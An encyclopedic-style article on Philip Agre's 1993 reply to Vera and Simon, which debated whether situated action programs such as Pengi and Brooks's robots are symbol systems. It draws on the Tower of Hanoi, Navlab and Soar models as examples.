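# Philip Agre's 1993 reply to Vera and Simon on situated action and symbols

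## Symbols, plans and the situated alternative before 1993

The artificial intelligence researcher Philip Agre published "The Symbolic Worldview" in the journal *Cognitive Science* in January 1993. It was a reply to *Situated Action* (1993), an article in the same issue in which Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon defended the theory that thinking is the processing of symbols. They defended it against a loose group of researchers who held that what people and machines do depends mainly on their moment-to-moment interaction with their surroundings, and much less on carrying out a prior plan. Vera and Simon argued that this view, known as situated action, was symbol processing under another name. One of their main examples was Pengi, a program that Agre and David Chapman had built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to play a video game.

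Simon had stated the symbolic position in 1976 with Allen Newell, his long-standing collaborator at Carnegie Mellon University. The situated alternative took shape about ten years later, partly in anthropology and partly among people who built AI programs and had grown dissatisfied with them.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds physical patterns, called symbols, and joins them into larger structures, called expressions. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions over time.

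Expressions connect with the world through designation. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The expression need not describe or resemble the object, as long as it gives the system this access. An expression can also designate a process, and Newell and Simon said that the system interprets the expression if it can then carry out the process. A computer does this whenever it runs a stored program.

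Newell and Simon added five requirements. A symbol may designate anything. Expressions must exist for every process the machine can carry out. The machine must be able to create any expression and change it in any way. Expressions must persist until something explicitly alters or deletes them, and there must be essentially no limit on how many the system can hold. Such a system is a universal machine, meaning that with the right program and enough memory, it can perform any computation that any computer can. Newell and Simon themselves noted its resemblance to ordinary general-purpose computers.

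The hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "General intelligent action" here means action of the same scope as human action, suited to the system's ends and adapted to its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence, not that every computer is already intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. The claim of necessity goes further than the point that a universal computer can imitate any process that can be specified, because it concerns how the intelligent thing itself works.

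Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, a short qualitative law that scientists can use to decide what kind of cause to look for. They also said that their hypothesis could be false and that only empirical evidence could settle the matter. The claim of necessity is easier to refute than the claim of sufficiency, since one generally intelligent creature that was not a symbol system would disprove it.

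### Plans as programs, and Suchman's objection

The hypothesis doesn't specify how a symbol system should act in the world. Most AI researchers of the 1970s and 1980s thought it should plan. This idea owed much to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), in which the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram described a plan as a hierarchical process that controls the order of an organism's operations, essentially the same thing as a computer program. A planning system builds an internal model of its situation, searches for a sequence of actions that would lead from there to the goal, and then executes the sequence. This fits the 1976 scheme easily, because the model and the plan are expressions and the system executes the plan by interpreting it.

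The robot Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute began to develop in the mid-1960s, is an example of this model. Its task was to move through a few rooms and push objects around. Its planning program, STRIPS, started from the goal, found actions that would achieve it, treated the preconditions of those actions as new goals, and worked backwards until it reached the present state. A second program, PLANEX, monitored the execution. After each step, it updated its record of the robot's position as if the planned movement had taken place, and added a margin of error. The system used a camera to find out where Shakey was only when the accumulated error grew large enough.

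That description of Shakey comes from Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), a doctoral thesis in anthropology that Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto issued as a report and that became a book in 1987. Suchman studied people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system, whose designers had assumed that a user's actions express an underlying plan. She argued that the machine's insensitivity to particular circumstances made the design workable but was also its basic limitation.

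Suchman began her wider argument about plans with a contrast between two navigators, taken from the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with an objective and responds to wind, waves, stars and the sound of water against the hull as they come. He can point towards his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman held that all action is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, however much planning precedes it. In her account, plans let people talk and reason about what they intend, and explain afterwards what they did. They are vague because they have to leave room for circumstances that nobody can foresee. (Her example of a canoeist studying rapids before a descent came up again in 1993.) Plans belong to practical life, she wrote, but "not as the generative mechanism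 of action", which is what the planning model mistook them for.

### Agre's criticism from inside AI

Agre reached similar conclusions by building programs. He took his doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, one of the centres of the field he was criticising. He later described the experience in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997), which he presented as lessons from trying to reform AI. Suchman had introduced him and Chapman to ethnomethodology, the branch of sociology that studies how people make their everyday conduct intelligible to one another.

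In his thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) argued that everyday activity is almost entirely routine and also improvised. People continually decide afresh what to do, but most of these decisions come out much as before because the world changes little from one moment to the next. The order in what they do arises in their interaction with a mostly benign world and does not require a representation of that order in anyone's head. The Shakey researchers had considered something like this in 1972, when they noted that making a whole new plan after every step would remove many problems of execution. They rejected the idea because it would take too much computation. Agre wanted to show that continually deciding afresh could take little computation.

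Agre's main technical complaint was about names. A conventional planner might have an instruction to move BLOCK-A onto BLOCK-B, which works in a simulated world because the simulation and the planner's model use the same names. In a real kitchen, the system has to work out which object each name refers to, which can be hard and is often pointless. If a housemate finishes the corn flakes and opens another box, the system has to record that the current box is CFB-137 rather than CFB-136, even though the difference doesn't matter for making breakfast.

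Agre had already objected that Newell and Simon's models of people solving puzzles treated scratch paper as part of memory, and so did not explain why people need paper at all. But he also borrowed from their work, describing Pengi's way of acting as a "dynamic version" of difference reduction. In this method, an early program by Newell, Shaw and Simon compared its current state with its goal and looked for an operator that would narrow the gap. Where their program worked in simulation, Pengi would narrow the gap by acting in the game.

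### How Pengi works

In the game Pengo, the player steers a penguin around a screen scattered with ice blocks while bees try to sting it. When the penguin or a bee kicks a block, the block slides and kills any creature it hits. The bees head roughly towards the penguin and change direction at random every few seconds, so a plan made several moves ahead tends to fail.

Pengi has a visual system, a very simple motor system, and a central system that selects actions. The central system consists of several hundred logic gates whose outputs depend only on their current inputs, which include the visual system's results from the present and previous clock cycles. It therefore has no memory of its own, and it contains no stored plan or map of the board. Its outputs go to the penguin's controls and back to the visual system to direct further looking.

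The visual system has about twenty operations, many of which use Pengi's six markers. A marker placed on a moving object moves along with it. Some operations check the marked things, for instance whether two of them are in line or have only empty space between them. Agre and Chapman's program took the answers from the game's own data instead of using working machine vision, though they tried to include only operations that a real visual system could plausibly perform.

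Agre's thesis describes one attack from beginning to end. An ice block is already in line with a bee, and the penguin stands a little way off.

1. On the first cycle of the game, marker 0 goes onto the penguin, where it stays.
2. Marker 2 keeps jumping among the moving objects near the penguin. When it lands on a bee that is closer than the one under marker 1, marker 1 moves to the closer bee. Marker 1 thus stays on the bee that matters most at present, whether Pengi is fleeing from it or attacking it.
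3. Marker 3 tries the ice blocks near the penguin. A block will do as a missile if it is standing still and has a clear path to the bee, and if the bee is not about to get to it first.
4. The gates compare the directions between penguin, block and bee. As long as the penguin is out of line with the block, they output a move that brings it into line.
5. Once the penguin is in line, that condition no longer holds, and a different set of gates outputs a move towards the block.
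6. When the penguin is next to the block, the output is a kick, and the block slides into the bee.

The numbering is for the reader, since Pengi has no list of steps and no counter to show which one it has reached. All the gates run on every cycle. Some propose actions and others block them, and a proposed action goes ahead if nothing blocks it. The penguin kicks because a block, a bee and a clear path are in the right arrangement at that moment. If the bee flies out of range halfway through the attack, the conditions for it no longer hold and other gates determine the next move.

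The same holds for what Agre called Pengi's best trick. When no block is in line with the bee, the penguin kicks one block so that it stops against another in the right place, then walks round and kicks it again. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, compared this with a four-step plan. A planner would make the last kick because its counter stood at four, whereas Pengi makes it because its visual system shows that the kick is likely to kill the bee, regardless of how the block got there.

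### The bee that is chasing me

A conventional program would give each bee a name, such as BEE-34 or BEE-35, and track its location. To apply a general rule about bees, it would have to match a variable to one named bee after another. Pengi instead uses what Agre and Chapman called deictic or indexical-functional representation, which picks out a thing by its present role for the agent, such as "the bee that is chasing me" or "the block I am kicking".

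Suppose marker 1 is on a bee that is chasing the penguin, and a second bee comes closer. Marker 2 lands on the second bee, the comparison favours it, and marker 1 moves to it. "The bee that is chasing me" is now a different bee, but only a marker in the visual system has moved. The central system has no name to replace. The same wires carry the answers to the same questions about whatever lies under marker 1, and the same gates respond to them. What Pengi's builders put into it about dealing with one bee therefore applies to every bee, without variables.

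The drawback is that Pengi cannot tell one bee from another. Agre himself raised the obvious objection that one bee might be especially dangerous. He replied that people also find it nearly impossible to follow one arbitrary monster through a video game, and that when they must keep track of a particular thing, they mark it or put it in a special place. He thought proper names were useful but belonged to natural language, which he considered too complicated to serve as the basic element of representation. He admitted that representing things by their roles can cause mistakes. Outside a café, he once put his coffee mug on his newspaper to hold it down. When he picked the mug up to drink, he forgot that it was also holding down the paper, which began to blow away.

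Pengi is weak evidence about intelligence in general. It played a little better than Agre did and won from time to time. But it could always see the whole board, whereas a person making breakfast cannot see everything relevant at once, and Agre said outright that its success proved nothing about breakfast. Its central system is also not a physical symbol system by the 1976 definition, because it stores no expressions and cannot make new ones. The signals on its wires could still count as symbols if designation is understood broadly enough, as Vera and Simon later understood it.

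### What Agre and Chapman claimed

Agre and Chapman's published statements about plans are milder than their reputation suggests. "Nobody could doubt that people often make and follow plans", they wrote in *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987), the paper that introduced the program. They argued that improvisation comes first and that any use of plans depends on it. In *What are plans for?*, republished in 1990, they said that many activities do require plans, and that a harder version of Pengo might. Such a plan would be more like directions from a friend than like a program. Three people who did not know the area found their way from Agre's flat to the subway with one sentence of directions, which left out a detour round a fence and named a street that had no sign, because they worked out what the words meant as they went. Agre and Chapman also corrected, in a footnote, a colleague who thought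 they denied that agents anticipate the future.

Chapman was blunter in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, his reply to a critic of Pengi. He recalled that in 1985 several researchers had independently realised that plans are not necessary in activity, "or necessarily useful". This is still a weaker claim than saying that nobody uses plans.

Agre and Chapman consistently rejected the internal world model and the idea that a symbol in the head refers to an object regardless of where the agent is or what it is doing. They did not reject representation altogether, although in a passage that Lee Spector quotes in the course notes *Situated Activity*, they said their studies had led them to question the whole framework of "reasoning with representations". In their 1986 conference paper, which Chapman has since put online at Meaningness, they had already proposed indexical-functional representations as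 the kind that routine activity uses. They also treated abstract reasoning as real, but as something that people build up from concrete activity and fall back on when routines break down. They even appealed to Simon's own parable of the ant, whose path is complicated because the ground is rough and the ant simply deals with each obstacle as it meets it. Two years later Agre called deictic representation "the fundamental type of representation".

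Two of Agre's remarks from 1988 complicate this reading. In his thesis, he insisted that phrases such as "the-bee-I-am-attacking" are labels for the theorist's convenience, "not symbols in agents' heads". In *Writing and Representation* (1988), a working paper about how people use written instructions, he said he was "not sure" that the things Pengi keeps track of should count as representations.

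Agre had also answered the argument that any such system must contain plans and variables if one looks at it in the right way. He replied that calling Pengi's circuitry a plan meant using the word "so broadly as to border on uselessness", and he said the same about variables. In 1993, Vera and Simon described situated action as claiming that planning and representation are irrelevant in everyday activity. This overstates what Agre and Chapman had written about planning. It also leaves out the alternative approach to representation they had spent several years working out, though Agre's own doubts about the word "representation" had left room for the misunderstanding.

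## Vera and Simon's case that situated action is symbolic

Vera and Simon argued that the programs offered as alternatives to symbol processing were themselves symbol systems, and that some ordinary symbolic programs already acted in the situated way. They admitted that their targets were a loose family of views and that "no single shoe will fit them all". These targets included people who study human activity in its real-life setting, as Suchman did, and people who build AI programs that do little planning. Agre and Suchman had commented on drafts of the article, as had James Greeno and Joyce Moore, who also replied to it in the same issue.

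Late in the article, Vera and Simon listed six claims that they attributed to various advocates of situated action:

1. It needs no internal representations.
2. It runs directly between the agent and the surroundings, with no internal plans in between.
3. The agent has direct access to affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the opportunities for action that the surroundings offer, such as a road fit for driving.
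4. It does not use productions, which are rules that link a condition to an action.
5. The environment that matters is a social one, and neither individual nor physical terms will define it.
6. It makes no use of symbols.

They partly accepted the fifth claim. They wrote that all human behaviour is social, because people acquire almost everything they know through other people. But they thought a simulation could usually take this knowledge as given. For example, the program KEKADA simulated several months of experiments by the biochemist Hans Krebs without modelling the laboratory where he had learned his methods. They rejected the other five claims, and most of their argument depends on what they meant by a symbol.

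### Symbols without words or awareness

For Vera and Simon, a symbol is a pattern that designates something. The system can compare two patterns and behave differently depending on whether they are alike. A pattern designates an object if the system can use the pattern to affect the object or be affected by it, much as in Newell and Simon's 1976 lecture. When certain stimuli reach the eyes, for instance, the system may create in memory a symbol CAT, which designates the animal and gives access to whatever the system has stored about cats. The system may create this symbol by mistake, when there is no cat. Other symbols designate actions, such as stroking the cat, or further symbols.

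Vera and Simon stressed that a symbol can take any physical form, that it need not be a word, and that nobody need be aware of it. They regarded the information in DNA as symbolic.

Advocates of situated action often appealed to what skilled activity is like for the person doing it. Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, two critics of symbolic AI, had observed that a driver going round a bend does not think about how far to turn the steering wheel, and is not aware of using one. Vera and Simon replied by describing what has to happen between seeing the bend and turning the wheel. In their account, perceptual processes encode the light on the driver's retinas as a curve in the road and put a symbol for the curve in memory. That symbol satisfies the condition of the production "if the road curves to the left, turn to the left". The production yields another symbol, "turn to the left", which motor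 processes decode into muscle movements. The driver is aware of following the road and of little else in the sequence.

Vera and Simon compared this with recognition. People know whom they have just recognised, but not how they did it. EPAM, an established symbolic model of perception and memory, simulates recognition by putting an encoded pattern through a series of tests. The model treats the symbol for the recognised thing as available to consciousness, but not the symbols for its features.

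This answers anyone who infers from the driver's unawareness that nothing symbolic is going on, but it does not show that symbols are involved. To show that, Vera and Simon relied on how easily a production system can model the sequence, but a model can have parts that the thing it models lacks.

Vera and Simon's argument about learning is stronger. As they understood the situated view, a tool "disappears" once a person has mastered it, and the relevant knowledge moves from the person's head to the interaction. They called this a sleight of hand, because the earlier knowledge is still in memory and has only stopped being conscious. When something goes wrong, the skilled user can again attend to the details, work out the fault and repair it. They granted that some of the information for the repair comes from looking again at the situation, but argued that the rest has to come from what the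 person already knows.

### Affordances in the head

Gibson held that people perceive affordances directly, so a person can see that a road is drivable without first recognising it as a road. Vera and Simon objected that there is no "curving road" on the retina. It has to be extracted from the pattern of light, which AI researchers had got computers to do only with great difficulty. In their view, the step that seems direct to the driver is the end of a long process, in which a simple symbol for a complicated scene triggers a simple symbol for a complicated movement. They concluded that "Affordances are in the head, not in the external environment", and identified them with what symbolic psychologists had long called chunks.

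Vera and Simon used the same idea to answer an objection they attributed to Wittgenstein, that a rule like the driver's would work only if the circumstances it applies to were fully specified. Suppose the road forks, with one branch curving left and the other going straight. They said that other productions, which direct attention, determine which branch counts as "the road", so the steering rule can stay as simple as it was.

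Vera and Simon make a good case that perceiving an affordance takes processing. Their further claim, that the affordance itself is in the head, is one they did not hold consistently. In their discussion of productions, they wrote that a nerve impulse "denotes the affordances that produced these stimuli", which makes affordances the things outside the head that symbols stand for. That usage fits their own remark that not all drivers get round all curves, since a driver who misjudges a bend has a symbol for an opportunity that isn't there.

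### The Tower of Hanoi

Vera and Simon's clearest demonstration uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that seems well suited to planning. It has three pegs and a set of disks of different sizes, which start in a pile on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The task is to move the pile to peg C, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. In a three-disk example, the disks are numbered 1 to 3 from smallest to largest.

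The recursive strategy breaks the task into smaller versions of itself. To get all three disks to C, the program must first get disks 1 and 2 to B, then move disk 3 to C, then get disks 1 and 2 to C. To get disks 1 and 2 to B, it must first get disk 1 to C. So before it moves any disk, the program has three goals on a stack: all three disks to C, the top two to B, and the top one to C. It deletes each goal once it is achieved and returns to the one beneath. Vera and Simon wrote this program as six productions, and it can output a complete solution without sensing the pegs.

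The perceptual strategy takes seven productions and keeps no stack. Before each move, the program looks for the largest disk that is not yet on C and sets itself the goal of moving that disk there. If the move is impossible, it finds the largest disk in the way, either on top of the first disk or on the peg where that disk has to go. It then replaces its goal with that of moving the obstacle to the third peg. It repeats this until it finds a disk that it can move. With three disks, it goes through these positions (the disks on each peg run from bottom to top):

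| Move | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C | What the program finds | Its move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty | Disk 3 belongs on C, but disk 2 is in its way. Disk 2 should go to B, but disk 1 is in its way. | Disk 1 to C |
| 2 | 3, 2 | empty | 1 | Disk 3 belongs on C. The largest disk in its way is disk 2, which is free to go to B. | Disk 2 to B |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Disk 3 belongs on C, but disk 1 is there. | Disk 1 to B |
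| 4 | 3 | 2, 1 | empty | Disk 3 belongs on C, and nothing is in its way. | Disk 3 to C |
| 5 | empty | 2, 1 | 3 | Disk 2 belongs on C, but disk 1 is on top of it. | Disk 1 to A |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Disk 2 belongs on C, and nothing is in its way. | Disk 2 to C |
| 7 | 1 | empty | 3, 2 | Disk 1 belongs on C, and nothing is in its way. | Disk 1 to C |

The recursive strategy produces the same seven moves but responds differently to interference. Suppose that after the fourth move, a bystander puts disk 3 back on A. The recursive program doesn't check the pegs, so it still has the goal of bringing disks 1 and 2 to C. It outputs its last three moves, all of them still legal, and stops with disk 3 on the wrong peg. The perceptual program checks the pegs, finds that disk 3 is the largest disk not on C, moves it there again and continues, using one extra move. It can also resume a half-finished puzzle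 or begin from a different arrangement, because it works out every move from the current position.

Vera and Simon concluded that the perceptual program meets all the criteria for situated action and is plainly symbolic. It keeps in memory its current goal and whether it can achieve that goal at the moment, but it has no plan and no model of the pegs. Vera and Simon simply assumed that the program could detect which disk was largest and which was in the way. Agre and Chapman took a similar shortcut by having Pengi read its visual information from the game's data.

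People use both strategies. In experiments by Simon and Yuichiro Anzai, newcomers to the puzzle often used versions of the perceptual strategy and moved towards the recursive one as they became more skilled. Vera and Simon described the opposite change in driving, where practice turns deliberate steps into automatic responses. So experts rely more on planning in some tasks and more on situated action in others. Many people also discover a rhythm for the puzzle, in which disk 1 moves every other time, disk 2 on half of the remaining turns, and so on. Any interruption can make them lose the rhythm, and Vera and Simon did not count this strategy as situated.

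Vera and Simon also cited DiBS, a production system by Jill Larkin that works mostly by responding to what is in view. It solves equations and the Tower of Hanoi, and could in principle brew coffee. Larkin recorded 100 errors by people making coffee. Seventy happened because people couldn't see something important about the equipment, such as whether the pot was already full. Such mistakes are to be expected from people who rely more on what they can see than on a mental model.

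### Planning and reacting together

Vera and Simon did not think that plans have to be fixed sequences. A chess master looks several moves ahead to choose the next move, then thinks again after the opponent replies. A plan may also consist of a few intermediate goals on the way to a distant one, with the steps between them left open. They called a plan a strategy if each action in it depends on information about the current situation, and suggested that most human plans are strategies. They saw no contradiction between planning and situated action, and gave examples of systems that did both.

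*Trial by Fire* (Cohen, Greenberg and colleagues, 1989) describes Phoenix, a real-time adaptive planner that fights simulated forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. Phoenix directs bulldozers, crews and aircraft, each of which has a reflexive part that works in seconds and a planning part that works over hours. The two parts are almost independent. If two bulldozers are due to meet at one side of the fire and the wind changes, the reflexes of the threatened bulldozer make it retreat at once, without waiting for the planner. The planning part detects the retreat only at its next routine check, and then revises the actions or chooses another plan. A "Fireboss" directs the whole operation. It has a map of the park but no sensors or reflexes, so it depends on the other agents for information. Cohen and colleagues chose this design because they did not believe that combinations of reflexes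 could manage resources or bring several agents together at a distant place. They named Agre and Chapman among those who had suggested that longer plans might emerge from reflexes.

Navlab, a robot vehicle at Carnegie Mellon, drove itself at 8 to 10 miles per hour over a half-mile course of suburban streets with three intersections. Vera and Simon added that it had since exceeded 40 miles per hour on a public highway. The vehicle described in Carnegie Mellon's *Annual Report 1991* (1991) had a hydraulic drive that limited it to 20 miles per hour, so the higher figure presumably refers to a later vehicle.

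In one version of Navlab, a neural network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points and produced a steering direction. It learned to do this from about five minutes of a person's driving. Pomerleau, Gowdy and Thorpe (1991) explained in *Combining artificial neural networks and symbolic processing for autonomous robot guidance* that such networks could stay on the road and avoid obstacles but could not follow a route to a destination. A rule-based program with a map followed the route and took over from the network when the vehicle had to turn.

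Vera and Simon called the whole of Navlab a symbolic system. Its builders used "symbolic" more narrowly, for reasoning with the map, and called the work of the networks "reactive." In a footnote, Vera and Simon said they believed the network was symbolic too, but declined to discuss it. They therefore gave no argument that the networks, the part of Navlab most like situated action, were symbolic.

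Chapman had complained that planners are designed for problems that can be solved once and for all, whereas a video game goes on and on. This complaint does not apply to Phoenix and Navlab, which kept revising what they did as their surroundings changed. But both systems also contained plans and maps, so they are not examples of symbolic systems that work without them.

### The Super Mario player

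Vera and Simon answered Pengi with a model of a person playing another video game. In *Towards Real-Time GOMS*, John, Vera and Newell (1990) had analysed 27 seconds of play by a nine-year-old expert at *Super Mario Bros. 3*. They based the model on Soar, a general symbolic architecture that Newell had helped to develop. At each moment, the model chooses among searching a block for treasure, collecting an item, attacking an enemy, avoiding a danger and moving on. In the opening seconds, it heads for the nearest block, interrupts this to attack an enemy that comes too close, and then goes back to the block, all without following a stored sequence.

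The model made 31 choices at this level, and only one was inconsistent with what the boy did. In that case, he had moved left to take a run-up towards coins that were not yet on the screen. He knew they were coming, but the model had no information about them. The model did much worse on individual button presses, predicting 46 of the 96 observed.

Vera and Simon said that John and colleagues had implemented a model of an expert player, which suggests more than the group had done. The model did not play the game. The researchers looked at each display, worked out by hand what the rules would choose, and pressed the buttons themselves. They also cautioned that this was the easiest level, where usually nothing happens if the player stops. The study shows that a few symbolic rules can account for much of what a skilled player chooses to do, but it does not show a symbolic program coping with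 a game at full speed, as Pengi did.

Vera continued this line of work with Lewis and Lerch in *Situated Decision-Making and Recognition-Based Learning* (1993), which described a Soar model of a person learning to use a cash machine. The model reads the instructions on the first visit. On a later visit, it finds a slot, applies the general knowledge that cards go into slots, and recognises that inserting the card is the first step. It never learns a complete plan. Vera and colleagues acknowledged that the theory of situated action had helped them design the model.

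Together with the Tower of Hanoi program, these models show that a symbolic program does not need a stored plan to choose its actions and can instead respond to what is in front of it. They do not show that anything that acts this way must use symbols. To argue for that, Vera and Simon turned to systems their opponents had built.

### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks at MIT built mobile robots, which he called Creatures, that wandered around offices without any central model of their surroundings. Each had several layers of control that worked in parallel. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third made it explore. Once a second, sonar sensors gave the lowest layer the distances and directions of nearby objects. If something was straight ahead, one component sent a command to halt. Another treated every object as a repulsive force and added up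 the forces, and the robot turned away if the total was strong enough. The higher layers could override the lower ones.

Brooks presented his robots, the Creatures, as intelligence without representation. Vera and Simon called them "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems", because they convert sensory information into symbols and process these to arrive at symbols for movement. The sonar readings are patterns that the robot uses to respond to objects, so Vera and Simon are right by their own definition. But calling the readings symbols does not give the Creatures the central model that Brooks left out, and Vera and Simon agreed that they had none.

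Vera and Simon doubted that Brooks's approach would go much further. They wrote that Simon's ant needs no central model, but that a chimpanzee carried to hidden food by a roundabout route will later return by the most direct one, which seems to require a lasting representation of the area. They also recalled that before Navlab, Charles Thorpe's group at Carnegie Mellon had built indoor robots much like Brooks's, which failed badly outdoors.

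### Pengi and the largest blocking disk

Vera and Simon took Agre and Chapman to be denying that Pengi uses symbols on the grounds that phrases such as "the bee that is chasing me" are not tied to one fixed object. Vera and Simon argued that the phrase is still "a perfectly good symbol" that denotes whatever bee is doing the chasing. They added that if a symbol had to have a fixed object, ordinary expressions such as "this", "she" and "that block" would not be symbolic either.

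Vera and Simon compared Pengi's phrase for a bee with "the largest blocking disk" in the Tower of Hanoi program. This phrase refers to disk 2 before the second move and disk 1 before the third, much as Pengi's phrase refers to different bees at different times. Both phrases describe a thing by its current role in the activity. Vera and Simon were right that a program can use such descriptions and still be symbolic in the ordinary sense.

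The comparison shows that the Tower of Hanoi program and Pengi respond to the same kind of fact about the world, but they do so by different means. When the Tower of Hanoi program finds the largest blocking disk, it assigns that disk to a variable, J, and forms the goal of moving disk J. The Super Mario model likewise has labels for particular blocks and enemies, and rules with variables that range over them. Pengi was designed to work without matching variables to named objects in this way.

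Vera and Simon's other evidence was Pengi's markers. They argued that the markers must be part of an internal representation because they are not physically attached to the bees and blocks. Even if somebody marked the objects with a paint sprayer, they said, Pengi would have to detect and interpret the paint each time. They thought it unreasonable to suppose that a pattern of interaction could arise "magically" without some change of state inside the agent. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks Pengi has no relevant internal states, but Agre and Chapman had themselves described the markers and their purpose.

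Whether these states are symbols depends on the definition. Vera and Simon conceded that nobody need think of a "wired in" link between condition and action as symbolised, but said that the signals at either end still denote something and that there was every reason to regard them as symbols. By this standard, the signals on Pengi's wires are symbols. Critics would object that almost anything would then count as a symbol. But Vera and Simon's definition of a physical symbol system, like the 1976 definition, also requires the ability to build and store complex symbol structures. Pengi lacks this ability even if its markers and signals are symbols.

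Vera and Simon's doubts about Pengi's future do not depend on any definition. They thought a truly complex task requires an agent to organise things that it cannot currently see or that have not happened yet. In Pengo, everything relevant is on the screen, and the player controls only one penguin, whose actions need not be coordinated with a partner's. Pengi also needs rules that cover every possible state of the game in advance. Chapman's later program, Blockhead, used markers to stack lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", but all of its blocks were also in view. Vera and Simon thought the hard problem for both Pengi and the Super Mario model was learning, which neither program did.

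## Agre's reply: a worldview, not a theory

Agre accused Vera and Simon of relying on an indistinct worldview instead of defending a well-articulated theory, the psychologist Michael Dawson reports in *Symbols and Situations*, part of a LibreTexts online textbook. In the passage Dawson quotes, Agre wrote that they routinely claimed vindication by interpreting whatever was under discussion as "symbolic", even though "just about anything can seem 'symbolic' if you look at it right". Agre repeated the accusation in his title, "The Symbolic Worldview".

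A theory, in this contrast, rules something out. The germ theory would be wrong about any disease with another kind of cause, so researchers learned something when they found that scurvy comes from a poor diet. A worldview provides a vocabulary for describing anything that happens. It can be very useful, but its holders can't count each new description as confirmation, because they could have described any other outcome too. The distinction matters for Vera and Simon because Newell and Simon had presented the physical symbol system hypothesis as a claim that evidence could refute.

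Agre (1997) made a fuller version of this complaint, about planning, in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*. He wrote that AI researchers could interpret any structure or purpose in anyone's behaviour as the result of planning, which he regarded as a fact about their use of the word rather than a hypothesis about people. When they built programs, they used "planning" to mean a particular family of algorithms, but when they talked about human beings they used it for anything they could plausibly call by that name. He traced the habit to Miller, Galanter and Pribram, who used "Plan" sometimes for a simple feedback loop and sometimes for a branching structure like a linguist's diagram of a sentence. Someone who denied the narrow theory therefore seemed to deny that any coherent process orders human actions.

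In *Computation and Human Experience*, his book of the same year, Agre added that Miller and his colleagues had achieved this breadth, finding something planlike in every human activity, only by neglecting the aspects of activity that talk of plans plays down. He didn't direct this passage at Vera and Simon (the book's author index lists Simon but not Vera), but it describes the pattern that, by Dawson's account, he had objected to in 1993. Peter Slezak, a philosopher who thought that Vera and Simon had rebutted many of the situated claims, nevertheless wrote in *Situated Cognition* (1994) that there was some justification for Agre's talk of clashing worldviews.

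### What the definition leaves out

DNA, one of Vera and Simon's own examples, is a good test of the charge. They called its information "certainly represented symbolically", and it fits their definition of a symbol quite well. A cell's machinery matches a piece of genetic code against other molecules and, depending on the match, adds a particular building block to a protein. But this happens in bacteria and mushrooms too, so a process can be symbolic in this sense without involving thinking.

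Vera and Simon went further and counted the signals in wired-in connections as symbols. The knee-jerk reflex is one such connection, though the example is not in their article. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, a sensory nerve fires and sets off a motor nerve in the spinal cord, which makes the leg kick. Vera and Simon added that the activation of a neuron could be a symbol as readily as a tiny magnetic field in a computer. They gave no example of a nerve signal between sensation and movement that would not be a symbol.

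Vera and Simon did suggest a limit, but only on when the symbolic vocabulary is convenient. For events that last several hundred milliseconds, they thought it almost essential to regard productions as working on symbols, whereas for events of a few milliseconds a scientist might prefer to talk about neurons. In the same passage, they called productions "an essentially neutral language" for describing how information leads to action. Agre's charge is strongest here, because if the language is neutral, showing that it can describe a reflex or a robot is no evidence about how either works.

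The objection is weaker against Vera and Simon's treatment of Gibson, though Dawson uses that treatment as an example of how glib such redescriptions can be. Gibson denied that any retinal, neural or mental picture comes between a person and the surroundings. Vera and Simon turned his affordances into symbols stored in memory, so a theory that denied symbols any role in perception became a theory about symbols. But they did so on the grounds that seeing a curving road takes a great deal of processing, which is a claim about perception that could be wrong.

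Vera and Simon's definition of a symbol excludes some patterns, but it includes almost any internal state that affects behaviour. If a collision dents a robot's casing, the dent is a pattern, but it isn't a symbol for the robot unless the robot can detect it and behave differently because of it.

Vera and Simon's definition of a symbol system excludes much more, because it also requires the ability to build and store complex structures. At the end of the article, they extended this to patterns of arbitrary variety and complexity. A knee-jerk reflex doesn't meet this stricter wording, and neither does Pengi. Brooks's robots don't either, if Vera and Simon were right that they discard information once they have acted on it. Yet nine pages earlier, Vera and Simon had written that these robots and Pengi have categories for states of the world and functional descriptions of those states, and concluded,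 "With these characteristics, they satisfy the definition of a symbol system."

So Agre's charge holds for the step of counting the rival programs as symbolic, but not for the strict version of the hypothesis, which rules out a good deal. Vera and Simon didn't need that step to defend the hypothesis. The hypothesis is about systems with general intelligence, and nobody thought that Pengi or an office robot had that. They could have granted that Pengi was not a symbol system and predicted, in line with their existing doubts about its future, that it would never get far beyond video games.

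### The case for a broad definition

A broad notion of a symbol has a reasonable defence. Newell and Simon classed their hypothesis with the doctrine that living things consist of cells. That doctrine explains little about how any one animal works, but it brought plants, animals and bacteria into a single science and helped biologists decide where to look. A broad notion of a symbol might do the same for psychology and computing. Researchers can use it to compare a chess player, a driver and a program for the Tower of Hanoi in the same terms, and ask how much each stores and how much it takes from its surroundings. Vera and Simon thought that whether a given kind of behaviour is situated was an empirical question, and they expected different answers for different kinds.

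The particular models built within the framework are also specific enough to make predictions that can fail. Vera and Simon's two programs for the Tower of Hanoi respond differently when a bystander moves a disk, so an experimenter could interrupt people mid-puzzle and see which program they resemble. The model of the young *Super Mario* player did fail on many of the boy's button presses. In Agre's experience, AI researchers who heard that they had misunderstood knowledge or learning usually dismissed the criticism as beside the point. He named Newell and Simon's group as the main exception, because they would treat such a criticism as an empirical claim and argue that it was false.

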